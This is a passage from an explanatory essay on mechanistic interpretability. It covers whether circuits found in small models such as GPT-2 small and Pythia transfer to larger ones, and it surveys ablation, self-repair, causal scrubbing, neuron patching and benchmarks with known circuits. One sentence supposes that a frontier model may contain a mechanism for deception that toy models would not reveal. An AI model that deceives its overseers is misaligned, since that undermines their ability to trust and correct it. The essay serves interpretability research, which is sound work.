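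Even the functional claim depends on how abstractly one describes the function. The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan required an explanatory model to have parts that map onto the parts of the real mechanism. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes a looser version by Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, under which the internal structures need only match at a suitable level of abstraction. By this standard, two models could both "discard the repeated name" even if one uses two heads and the other five. But "outputs the name that occurs once" is too loose a description, because it fits every model that gets the answer right, and the claim about mechanism would then only repeat premise 2.

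Induction heads match across models on more axes than most known components. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mary Smith", the head raises the score of "Smith" after the next "Mary". It works with another head that attends to the preceding token. Trott reports in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that researchers have found induction heads in models of various sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and working with the same kind of previous-token head. He knows of no study of the configurational axis for induction heads.

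### Previous-token heads in 36 models

To try out the axes, Trott chose an even simpler component, a head that attends to the token just before the current one. Knowing the previous token helps with predicting the next, so he expected to find such heads even in very small models. He used Pythia, a family of English language models available with multiple seeds and with copies saved during training. He examined nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) at 16 points in training, most within the first 1,000 steps.

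Each model processed sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For every head h, Trott computed the average share of attention that goes from a token to its predecessor:

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that head h gives to token i − 1 when processing token i. A head that always attends only to the previous token scores 1. Trott then plotted the highest score in each model against the training step.

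In all four sizes, the score began to climb at around 1,000 steps, when the models had processed roughly 2 billion of their 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variance. On average, the score trajectories had a correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between two models of different sizes. The scores of larger models began to climb a little earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

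These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because a correlation ignores differences in height, and any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. A correlation of 0.95 is therefore compatible with the differences in onset and peak that Trott also found. All 36 models also learned from the same data, so the experiment can't show whether the timing would be the same with different data. It does give good evidence for the modest claim that Pythia models of these sizes develop strong previous-token attention early and at nearly the same step.

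Position was much less consistent than timing. In the six-layer, 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token heads usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and later layers attended less to the previous token on average. When Trott divided each head's previous-token attention by its attention to the current token, the findings about position changed but those about timing did not.

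Trott calls the experiment a purely behavioural assessment of the heads and says that establishing what they do would take a causal intervention such as ablation. In Xu's ablations, Pythia 1B needed its previous-token heads for the Mary-and-John task but not the heads that look like name movers. A head's attention pattern therefore does not by itself establish whether the model relies on that head.

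### Lineage, design and shared demands

A match on these axes in a few models is more useful if we have reason to expect it in others. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers have mostly described which mechanisms trained networks contain, and have done less to explain how and why those mechanisms form. Without that explanation, it is hard to know which differences between two networks would prevent a mechanism found in one from forming in the other. There are still three main reasons to expect a match in other models.

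The best reason to expect two models to share a mechanism is that one was made from the other. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. The fine-tuned model starts with every weight of the original, so head 9 in layer 5 is the same head in both until training changes it. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) reviews studies in which fine-tuning often changed little outside the top layers, though this varied somewhat between tasks. A circuit in the early layers is therefore more likely to survive fine-tuning than one near the output, where GPT-2 small's name movers act. But a particular circuit can change even if the two models are similar overall. Fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, for example, is meant to change a small part of its behaviour and may leave nearly everything else as it was.

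Shared design and data are the next best ground for expecting two models to be alike. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison of language models in which models from the same family were more alike than models from different families, and lower layers were generally more alike across designs than higher ones. Models of different designs could also have similar representations at the level of whole layers, even though their individual neurons differed. The similarity within families makes an inference from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M safer than one from Pythia to a model of another family. But even models made with the same recipe can differ in how many heads it takes to redirect the output, as the six models of GPT-2 small's design showed.

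A frontier model shares no lineage with GPT-2 small and differs from it in design and training data. Inferring that a mechanism found in one also exists in the other therefore depends mostly on the assumption that similar demands produced similar mechanisms in both.

### The universality hypothesis

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known statement of the idea that separate networks converge: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called this universality and offered it as one of three deliberately speculative claims, which they compared with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims became part of modern biology, but the third, that cells form somewhat like crystals, was badly wrong.

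Their evidence came from image classifiers. They had found neurons that respond to curves in four networks with different designs, AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. All four also contained high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Some of these low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual database of objects. The high-low frequency detectors are the more interesting case because Olah and colleagues hadn't expected them. People who look for curve detectors may be generous about what counts as one, but that bias can't explain the first discovery of a feature they hadn't thought of. It could still have affected the search in the other networks, where they knew what to look for.

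Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. They pointed out that two neurons can be highly correlated and still detect different things, such as fur texture and dog bodies. A proper test would establish what several features respond to, then show that those same features form in many models and that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Only the last step concerns circuits, and finding curve detectors in four networks does not show that the weights between features match.

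Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for every new model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to choose a few important models to study and hope that these don't change every year. They also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and others have to be learned again for each model. Results on language models so far seem to fit this description, since induction heads turn up widely, but Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE depend on different heads for the same sentence about Mary and John.

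### Whether hard tasks leave fewer solutions

The universality hypothesis doesn't explain why networks would converge. Cao and Yamins proposed a reason in 2024. Under their contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions will be more alike. Almost any network can tell a square from a circle on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories, whatever the angle and lighting. Two networks that can are therefore more likely to have something important in common.

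The principle that harder tasks have more similar solutions does not follow from their having fewer solutions. Suppose that task A is harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. Then the solutions to A are a subset of the solutions to B. If a hundred methods solve B and only two of them solve A, those two may still be the pair that differ most. We therefore need a further reason to think that the remaining solutions are similar.

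Yamins and Nayebi try to supply one with mathematics. In a simple layered network, each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. It then applies a function such as ReLU, max(z, 0), which replaces negative values with zero. Take two networks, A and B. They are *weakly aligned* at a layer if a fixed linear map turns A's values into B's for every input x:

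z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a

*T* mixes and rescales the values, and *a* shifts them. The networks are *strongly aligned* if each unit in A has its own counterpart in B, with the same values up to a scale factor. Weak alignment, unlike strong alignment, allows the information in one unit of A to be spread over many units of B.

Their first theorem concerns networks that are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers. ReLU puts a bend in a unit's response at the point where z crosses zero. A linear map can mix and stretch responses, but it can't remove the bend. If the two networks still match after the ReLU, their bends must therefore be in the same places, which means that the individual units match too. This holds only for units that the task really uses, and that is where difficulty comes in. Let d be the number of units in A's layer, and m the smallest number of used units with which a network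 of this design can solve the task. Then:

share of A's units with a counterpart in B ≥ m / d

If the layer has 1,000 units and the task needs at least 600, the theorem guarantees that at least 600 of them have counterparts. For an easy task that needs only 10, it guarantees only that at least 10 do.

The second theorem removes the need to assume that the networks are already aligned at neighbouring layers. If two networks match at their last layer and contain no redundant units, then except in rare cases they must also match at each earlier layer, one after another back towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". They extend the results to transformers, where individual units match inside the attention and MLP parts but not in the residual stream. So a researcher should look for counterparts among heads and MLP neurons, and shouldn't expect the 200th number in one model's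 residual stream to correspond to any single number in another's.

If real networks met these conditions, premise 3 would be well supported for hard tasks. The most doubtful condition is that they contain no redundant units. GPT-2 small has spare heads that take over when a researcher removes the usual ones, which looks like redundancy. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network can have far more parameters than it needs and still use most of the units in a layer. They note that language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. They don't claim to have settled the question, and propose measuring redundancy by pruning networks or retraining them with narrower layers.

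They also assume that training does not steer networks towards the rare exceptions. They show that these exceptions have probability zero if every setting of the parameters is equally likely, but training does not choose settings at random. They see no reason why training should favour the exceptions, and leave the question to future work.

Real networks also match only approximately at the last layer. The approximate version of the second theorem allows for this, but the error can grow by some factor L at each layer going backward, and the bound includes the square of each factor. If L were 2 at each of ten layers, the squared error could grow by a factor of about a million (2^20), and the theorem would guarantee nothing unless the mismatch at the last layer was tiny. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these factors for any standard design, so it's unclear whether the theorem guarantees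 anything useful for a model with dozens of layers.

GPT-2 small was trained to predict text in general, which is very hard, but choosing between Mary and John is a tiny part of that task. A network trained to predict all of its training text may still have several good ways to do this one part. The differences among the six GPT-2-style models are consistent with this, as are the odd-or-even networks, which solved an easy task with different numbers of critical units.

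Some evidence fits the principle. Yamins and Nayebi cite an experiment on recurrent networks, whose units feed back into each other. Harder tasks made the activity of networks trained from different seeds more similar but their weights more different. In Trott's terms, a hard task may make two networks match in function without making them match in configuration. The principle is narrower than the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that even networks trained on different tasks come to represent the world alike.

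A separate objection applies to brains because, as *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) points out, they gained their capacity under evolutionary and developmental constraints that artificial networks do not share. A larger network may predict brain activity better without coming any closer to mechanisms that depend on this history. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends using mechanisms found in a model to generate hypotheses about another scientific domain, then testing them there. That advice would also suit language models, because none of the reasons to expect the same mechanisms is strong enough to replace a test in the target system.

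### Breaking the extrapolator's circle for a circuit

Testing the target brings back the extrapolator's circle, because researchers who can test the frontier model may seem to have no use for GPT-2 small. Steel's solution was to compare the two systems only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Researchers learn what the stages are by studying the source, and use other knowledge about such systems to help choose which stages to check.

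The name circuit detects the repeated name, turns attention away from it and copies the other name. Models could differ in the first stage, but this is not especially likely. Detecting repetition is useful in almost any text, and induction heads, which also depend on finding an earlier occurrence, appear in models of many sizes. Differences in the other two stages are much more likely, because Xu's three models relied to different degrees on the heads that carry them out.

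A researcher with access to the frontier model could begin with the suppressing and copying. She would look for late heads that attend to names and lower the right name's score when removed, and for earlier heads that influence where these late heads attend. Then she would run the sentence in which John gives the drink, but replace the earlier heads' output with their output from the sentence in which Mary gives it. If the model works like GPT-2 small, the late heads should shift their attention from "Mary" to "John", and the logits should shift toward "John" too.

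This experiment would also detect some differences at the stage she skipped. Suppose the model suppresses whichever name came second, whether or not it is repeated. "John" comes second in both sentences, so the replacement would change nothing and the claim would fail. The experiment could miss a route to the answer that bypasses these heads. To look for one, she could ablate the heads and measure how much of the preference for the right name remains.

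If the experiment succeeded, she would have direct evidence about suppression and copying in the frontier model, but would still rely on the analogy for how the model detects repetition. She would be assuming less than the original claim did, and it would be clearer what she was assuming. She would also have avoided most of the work of tracing a circuit from scratch.

Better software could make the savings less important. Trott considers the objection that nobody will need to extrapolate if automated tools can find the circuits in every new model. He replies that researchers would still want to know what makes two models alike, and would need terms for describing which circuits recur and where they differ. This is a persuasive defence of the theory, but part of the objection still holds, because with fast and reliable tools, the safest way to learn how a particular model works would be to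 examine that model.

### Toy models as laboratory organisms

Toy models are the easiest sources to study and the least like the target. Researchers disagree about what counts as one. kindxiaoming's *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* sorts research by whether the data and the network are simple or complex, and applies the term to everything except complex networks with complex data, so it includes large networks studied on simple, controlled tasks. On this view, what to simplify should depend on the goal. Someone who wants an exact account of how a kind of attention emerges should simplify both the data and the network, while someone who wants to break down a language model's abilities can keep the network large and simplify only the tasks.

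Toy models are useful for much the same reason as the squid axon, which is that researchers can get inside them. *Which Circuit is it?*, a series of toy-model experiments, notes that in a small enough network one can sometimes list every possible subcircuit and modify each with care. Nobody can do this in a frontier model. With such a list, a researcher can find out whether a circuit is the only one that fits the results or just the first one she found. She can also test her methods on a network whose computation she already knows. If a technique picks out the wrong mechanism there, she has good reason to distrust it where she can't check the answer.

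A toy model can also refute a general claim. The 30 odd-or-even networks are enough to disprove the claim that networks with the same design and the same perfect score always use the same number of critical units. Their differences from language models don't matter here, as long as the claim is about networks in general.

Toy models are much weaker evidence about which mechanism a large model uses, partly because of the contravariance principle. The Transmitter reports that networks of one to four neurons can solve many of the tasks that neuroscientists use to study decisions, such as repeated choices between two levers with different rewards. A task that four neurons can solve barely constrains how a network of billions solves it. Yamins and Nayebi advise neuroscientists to prefer complex, natural tasks to highly simplified ones, because a simplified task may have many solutions that the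 brain doesn't use. This advice conflicts with the main appeal of toy models, which is that people can understand them completely. If a toy task is made hard enough to force convergence, people may no longer be able to fully work out its solution.

The other objection is that some mechanisms may appear only in large networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that findings from toy models may not apply to such networks. colah gives two examples. Some of the largest vision networks seem to split the high-low frequency detector into several more specialised ones, such as separate detectors for medium-low and high-medium contrasts. In language models of the GPT-3 generation, basic arithmetic improved abruptly at about 10 billion parameters, and colah was tempted to read this as a change in the model's internal strategy.

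The split detectors are the better evidence because they are a difference in the parts themselves, whereas a score can rise abruptly without a new mechanism. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of a sum right, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 60% to 90%. If the digits are independent, its chance of a correct answer rises from about 8% to 59%, but it may just be using the same method more reliably. To show that the strategy changed, researchers have to look inside models on both sides of the jump.

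Still, the objection is right that a mechanism missing from a toy model may exist in a larger network, which has more capacity or faces demands that the small one never did. Trott found previous-token heads at all four model sizes, but the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and he had picked a component simple enough to expect in the smallest. A safety researcher who finds no sign of a mechanism for deception in a toy network has learned almost nothing about whether a frontier model contains one.

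## Testing the mechanism in the simple system

If researchers are wrong about how the source system works, it hardly matters how closely the target resembles it. Premise 1 claims that certain heads in GPT-2 small matter when the model chooses "Mary", and that they matter because they detect, suppress and copy names. The second claim is much harder to test, because a head could be essential to the answer without carrying any information about Mary or John, just as a radio needs its power supply even though the power supply doesn't affect which station is playing.

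Researchers usually start by finding candidate parts of the model. They then remove those parts, restore them and remove everything else, replace their activity with activity from chosen inputs, and finally predict what the model will do on new inputs.

### Finding the parts and removing them

Every component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so the logits are a sum of contributions. Ferrando and colleagues write out this sum, which has one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token. A researcher can therefore calculate how much each head directly favours "Mary" over "John". This calculation misses heads that act through other heads, such as those that mark the repeated name. Activation patching also finds these heads, but it needs a separate run for each component or connection, and a large model has many.

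*CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for circuit analysis, describes a faster method called attribution patching. It estimates the effect of every connection at once from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes. If an activation is 2 and the gradient is 0.3, setting the activation to zero should lower the output by about 0.6. The estimate is accurate only if the change in output is roughly proportional to the change in activation. ACDC, a slower search method, avoids this assumption by actually removing connections and keeping those that matter. But *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) warns that when a method tests components one after another, the order can affect the result, and the circuit may be too large or wrong.

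These searches identify parts that the network may depend on. To test whether it does, researchers ablate those parts and compare the drop in performance with the drop from ablating other parts. For example, when researchers at Anthropic removed induction heads from language models, the models became worse at using earlier text to predict later text.

A part can also be important even if removing it does little damage. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, other heads took over their role. Researchers call this *self-repair*. They measure it by comparing a head's direct contribution to the right token's logit with how far that logit falls when they remove the head. If a head adds 2 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.5.

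*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) made this comparison for each head in Pythia 1B on a million tokens of the model's training data. To avoid measuring noise, it averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens to which that head contributed most. Many heads in the later layers showed incomplete self-repair, so removing them still had a small, noticeable effect.

In GPT-2 small, some of the repair comes from heads that were counteracting the name movers. These negative heads lower the score of a name that earlier heads have already raised. After a researcher removes the name movers, the correct name's score is raised less, so the negative heads lower it less. The name then recovers part of its lead without any backup component taking over. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated three name movers and attributed 39% of the repair to two negative heads. Other heads repaired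 the damage by a different mechanism.

A small effect from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant. Removing heads both singly and in groups is safer. Neuroscientists face a similar problem, and *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* suggests lesioning combinations of elements in artificial networks to predict which brain regions are worth stimulating.

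### Keeping only the parts

Removing the name movers shows, at best, that they are necessary for the task. To test whether a circuit is enough on its own, researchers ablate everything outside it. The 87% for GPT-2 small's name circuit came from this test. The figure depends on whether the rest of the network is set to zero, an average or values from another sentence. According to *CircuitKIT*, this choice can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits, so the toolkit reports several checks instead of a single score.

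The test is also easy to pass with a large circuit, since the whole network reproduces its own behaviour perfectly. Researchers want the smallest circuit that works, and *Explaining the Explainer* accepts a small loss of performance in exchange for fewer parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned such requirements into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in it, and whether every part is needed. It applied them to six circuits from earlier research. One, which completes the documentation of Python functions, passed the test of whether every part is needed. Removing 20% of the connections from two others made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

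Unneeded parts of a circuit cause particular trouble when researchers use the circuit as a guide to another model. Someone who searches a frontier model for every connection in a published circuit may wrongly conclude that the mechanism is absent because some connections are missing, even though those connections did nothing in the original model.

### Causal scrubbing

Removing some parts, or everything except them, doesn't show what those parts compute. To test that, researchers can replace a part's activity on one input with its activity on another, chosen to share some properties with the first and differ in others. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned this idea into a strict test of a whole explanation at once.

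Its method starts from the claim that a head doesn't matter, which means that the head's output carries no information relevant to the task. The claim doesn't imply that the head could output any value, since absurdly large ones would wreck the network. Setting the output to zero is a poor test because later parts of the network may never have received a zero from that head. A better test is to replace the output with the head's output on another, randomly chosen input. The replacement values are of the usual kind but don't depend on the sentence the model is processing.

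The same reasoning applies to parts that do matter. Suppose the hypothesis is that a head signals only that John is the repeated name. We should then be able to replace its activity with its activity from any other sentence that repeats John, whether he gives someone a drink at the store or a ring at the office, without making the model's answer wrong. If the swap does make it wrong, the head was conveying something more, or something else.

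The full procedure is:

1. Write the explanation as a diagram of steps, and match each step to a part of the network.
2. Choose an input and work backwards from the output.
3. For each part in the explanation, pick a random input on which its step has the same value as on the original, and take the part's activity from there. Repeat this for the parts that feed into it.
4. For each part that the explanation leaves out, take its activity from any random input.
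5. Run the network with all of these swaps, repeat for many inputs, and compare its performance with that of the untouched network.

Redwood illustrates step 3 with a network that takes in three numbers. One part of the network supposedly checks whether the first number is greater than 3, and a second part does the same for the second number. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number greater than 3, so the first part's activity on one input should be interchangeable with its activity on the other. The second part's activity should not be interchangeable, since 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

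Redwood tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether the parentheses in a sequence are balanced. The explanation had three claims. The first was that three heads pass the important information to the output, with two checking that the sequence opens correctly and has as many closing as opening parentheses, and the third checking that no parenthesis closes before its partner opens. The other two specified where these heads get their information. On the scale Redwood used, 100% is the untouched network's performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. When the first claim was tested with one of the others, the network recovered 84% or 88% of its performance, depending on which was added. With all three, it recovered only 72%.

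The score fell because a more detailed explanation permits more swaps. The full explanation could combine activity from as many as 51 inputs in a single run, so small errors at each step had many chances to lower the score. The result suggests that the explanation was roughly right but missed some routes or misdescribed some features.

Redwood's results on induction heads are more surprising, because many researchers thought they understood these heads. The textbook account, in which the head matches only the current token, recovered 35% of the performance in a two-layer model. Redwood then allowed the head to match three consecutive tokens instead of one and to use additional signals from the first layer, which raised the figure to 86%. The simple account is partly right, but on its own it would have been a poor guide to what to look for in a larger model.

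Causal scrubbing can still pass a wrong explanation. It can't separate two properties that always occur together in the test sentences. In the sentence about Mary and John, the repeated name is also the person who gives the drink. If this is true of every test sentence, a head that detects the giver will look like a head that detects the repeated name. An explanation may also score too well if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer. For instance, if it leaves out GPT-2 small's negative heads, the swaps scramble their signals and may remove a handicap that the real network has.

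Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the paper, later wrote that the method had given mediocre results on the Mary-and-John task. He doubted that researchers had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and his team gave up interpretability research a few months after the work. Another researcher replied that he had applied the test to toy networks that do modular arithmetic, and that the explanations of those networks held up well. If both are right, explanations do best on the strictest test in the simplest systems, which are also the least like a frontier model.

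The percentages are also hard to interpret. One author admitted to being "pretty confused" about them after a few months. They are most useful for comparing explanations of the same behaviour in the same network. A score of 72% does not mean that researchers have found 72% of the mechanism. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a more general theory of when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network.

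### Neurons that matter without carrying the answer

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives a simple example of why testing content matters. It is a preprint by a single engineer and uses few questions and small models, so its numbers are rough, but its experiments are unusually thorough for the neurons they cover.

The first experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 0.6 billion parameters. It answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the *margin*:

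m = logit(right option) − logit(wrong option)

A positive margin means that the model scores the right option higher. He looked for influential MLP neurons in two layers and chose twelve, six by their measured effect and six by a gradient estimate. He intervened only at the last token, from which the model produces its answer.

Setting all twelve neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while doing the same to twelve random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to the effect of the group. The same group also cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions that had not been used to choose it. These results suggest, but do not establish, that Yavuz had found the neurons that store knowledge of capital cities.

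Then he replaced the twelve neurons' values with the values they had on other questions about capitals. The margin barely moved, whether or not the two questions had the same correct letter, so there was no sign that the neurons carried information about the city or the letter.

The reason is that these neurons' values hardly change from question to question. A typical value had a magnitude of about 2.5 and differed by only about 0.12 from the neuron's average on the other questions, so setting a neuron to zero moved it roughly twenty times as far as a swap would. Like the radio's power supply, these neurons provide a nearly constant signal that the rest of the network depends on. Removing that signal weakens the preference for Paris, but it would also weaken the preference for the right answer to a question about Stockholm.

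Yavuz claims only that he found no evidence of question-specific content on these questions. All of them were about capitals and called for a letter as the answer, so swapping values between them could not reveal a signal for either of those shared features. A test for such a signal would have to swap in values from a different kind of question.

The experiment also shows that a test on new inputs is more useful when the prediction helps distinguish between explanations. The prediction that removing these neurons would lower the margin held on the ten new questions, but it would have held whether the neurons carried the answer or just a constant signal. Wang and colleagues tested a more useful prediction when they repeated both names and checked whether GPT-2 small would make mistakes. We would not particularly expect a model that identified the right name in some other way to fail on those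 inputs.

### How many neurons it takes to change an answer

Yavuz's second experiment used two-step questions. Answering "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" requires identifying the main character as Simba and then his father's killer as Scar. Simba is the *bridge* between the question and the answer. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had removed 18 neurons from the much larger Qwen3-32B, which changed the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 24% after this removal, compared with 91% after the removal of 18 random neurons. Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change.

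Yavuz did not have enough computer memory to run the 32-billion-parameter model, so he used three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. He wrote 20 two-step questions and kept those that each model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1. For these questions, the margin is the logit of the answer minus the logit of the bridge. He again picked twelve neurons for each question, but this time he patched in their activity from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" An answer *flips* when patching makes the bridge's logit higher than the answer's. He tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons, including the empty one.

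| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all twelve neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching twelve random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons that flip the *Lion King* answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer | 3 | 7 | 7 |

These neurons seem to carry more content than those in the capital experiment. Patching them lowered the right answer's logit and also raised the bridge's, by a median of 4.1. When Yavuz patched the same neurons in a different two-step question, using activity from that question's own first step, the effect was much weaker. But activity from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the original margin by 85% to 92%. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer, which doesn't require any information about Simba.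 These small models also tend to answer with the bridge when they make mistakes, so patching may be triggering an error they already tend to make.

In 17 of the 28 cases where patching all twelve neurons flipped the answer, two groups with no neuron in common could each flip it alone. Individual effects that add up could explain this without two separate mechanisms. If patching each neuron lowered the margin by 0.5 and the margin started at 2.5, patching any six neurons would flip the answer, and so would patching the other six. If the margin started at 4, it would take nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The real neurons have unequal effects that don't add up exactly, but the sum of their individual effects, scaled down slightly, predicted the effects of subsets well.

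The results fit this explanation. Non-overlapping groups existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this comparison needs repeating. He identified the non-overlapping groups from the logits and did not check what text the models would produce. He did check the text for the four small groups for the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B. All four made the model answer "Simba", but they had two neurons in common.

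The claim that these twelve neurons change the answer can be true even if the model needs only four of them, or if a different four would work. A researcher looking for the same mechanism elsewhere would do better to start from what the neurons convey than from this particular group, which had much less effect on other two-step questions even in the same model.

### A microprocessor as the test subject

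Nobody has a known-correct account of how GPT-2 small or Qwen3 works, so it is difficult to tell when one of these tests has given the wrong result. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of its 3,510 transistors. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

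The lesion experiment tested whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game when one transistor was forced to stay on. Lesioning any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Lesions to another 200 stopped two games and lesions to 186 stopped just one, while the rest had no effect. A neuroscientist who interpreted the chip like an animal's brain might conclude that the transistors needed only for *Donkey Kong* were specialised for that game.

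The chip has no transistor dedicated to *Donkey Kong*. Its transistors make up simple devices, such as circuits for adding numbers, which any program can use. A lesion that stops only *Donkey Kong* probably damages an operation that the game needs while starting up and the other two games don't. The game does fail without that transistor, but this is weak evidence of what the transistor does, and Jonas and Kording doubted that the result would generalise to other games.

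The other methods did no better at explaining the chip. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of the five that the researchers examined was directly involved in setting it. The researchers also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, a few of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Finding these real features of the chip did not explain how it processes information, just as finding a feature with a probe does not explain how a neural network processes information.

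*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had already raised the worry about lesions. In its example, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. She picks out the few with faulty displays, finds that they all have damage to the video card, and concludes that the card is necessary for the display. Her conclusion is correct, but it doesn't explain how a video card works.

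Jonas and Kording agreed that a processor is very different from a brain. Neurons work in parallel, receive far more inputs than transistors, and evolved rather than being designed. But many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, its behaviour is not random, and researchers can record or change any part of it. Jonas and Kording therefore saw little reason to expect their methods to work better on brains.

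Benster points out in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that a lesioned chip usually either runs or crashes, while a lesioned brain often just behaves a little differently. He describes a study in which researchers used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons that were active when zebrafish larvae swam. Some lesions made the fish swim less vigorously. Another, in an area that researchers thought was important for swimming, made them swim more often. Such changes in behavior may be more informative than a crash, though Benster accepts that lesions throughout a microprocessor would not show how it works.

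He also points out that the zebrafish researchers stimulated small groups of neurons, which Jonas and Kording did not try on the chip. If researchers could set the inputs of a small part of the chip and read its output, they could work out that the part adds. Activation patching does something similar in a neural network. The microprocessor experiment is therefore strong evidence against inferring what a part does from the damage caused by removing it, but much weaker evidence against methods that control the part's inputs.

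Jonas and Kording thought that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The Mary-and-John task comes closer to this than a video game does, because it involves one decision and researchers can change the names while leaving the rest of the sentence alone. They can also begin with a hypothesis about what they will find, just as someone who knew about adders could have searched the chip for one.

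### Transformers with known circuits

Microprocessors are too unlike transformers to test every interpretability method well. For example, many methods are designed for attention heads, which a chip doesn't have. Researchers have therefore built transformers whose circuits they know in advance.

The program Tracr builds such transformers without training. A person writes an algorithm in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of attention heads and MLPs, and Tracr converts it into weights. For instance, a RASP program that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are opening parentheses can use an MLP to mark those tokens and a head to average the marks. Since the programmer knows which part does which step, she can check whether a method for finding circuits picks out the right parts.

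The weights of these networks are very different from trained weights. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own part of the residual stream, whereas trained networks often store many features in overlapping patterns. A method may therefore work on a compiled network only because the variables are stored separately.

InterpBench is a collection of test networks that aims to be more realistic than compiled networks. It trains an ordinary transformer to carry out the same algorithm as a compiled one. The training procedure swaps activity between two inputs in a part that is supposed to hold a certain value, and adjusts the weights until the output changes as the algorithm requires. It also trains the network so that swaps outside the intended circuit have no effect. The resulting network has a known circuit and weights more like those of a normally trained model.

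This is still hard to do. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 algorithms to the collection in this way, but only eight were usable. One failed to compile within the time limit. For the other 21, the trained transformer did not reproduce the algorithm's behaviour on new inputs, so there was no reliable answer key to test a method against. The usable algorithms may also be the ones that transformers learn most easily, in which case the benchmark would make methods look better than they are.

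Even the successful networks differ from GPT-2 small, because training forces the computation into chosen parts and stops the others from interfering. Self-repair by heads outside the circuit should therefore be rare. A method that removes one head at a time could find every important part of such a network but miss the name movers' backups in GPT-2 small, which do little until the name movers are removed. So success on a network with a known circuit is only weak evidence that a method will work on GPT-2 small.

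## Checking whether another mechanism would fit as well

A circuit can pass tests of removal, sufficiency and swapping that a different circuit would also pass. If several explanations fit GPT-2 small's choice of "Mary" equally well, a researcher who knows only one of them may look for the wrong thing in a frontier model. Neuroscientists have studied this problem in the neural circuits that control the stomachs of crabs and lobsters.

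### One rhythm from many circuits, several behaviours from one

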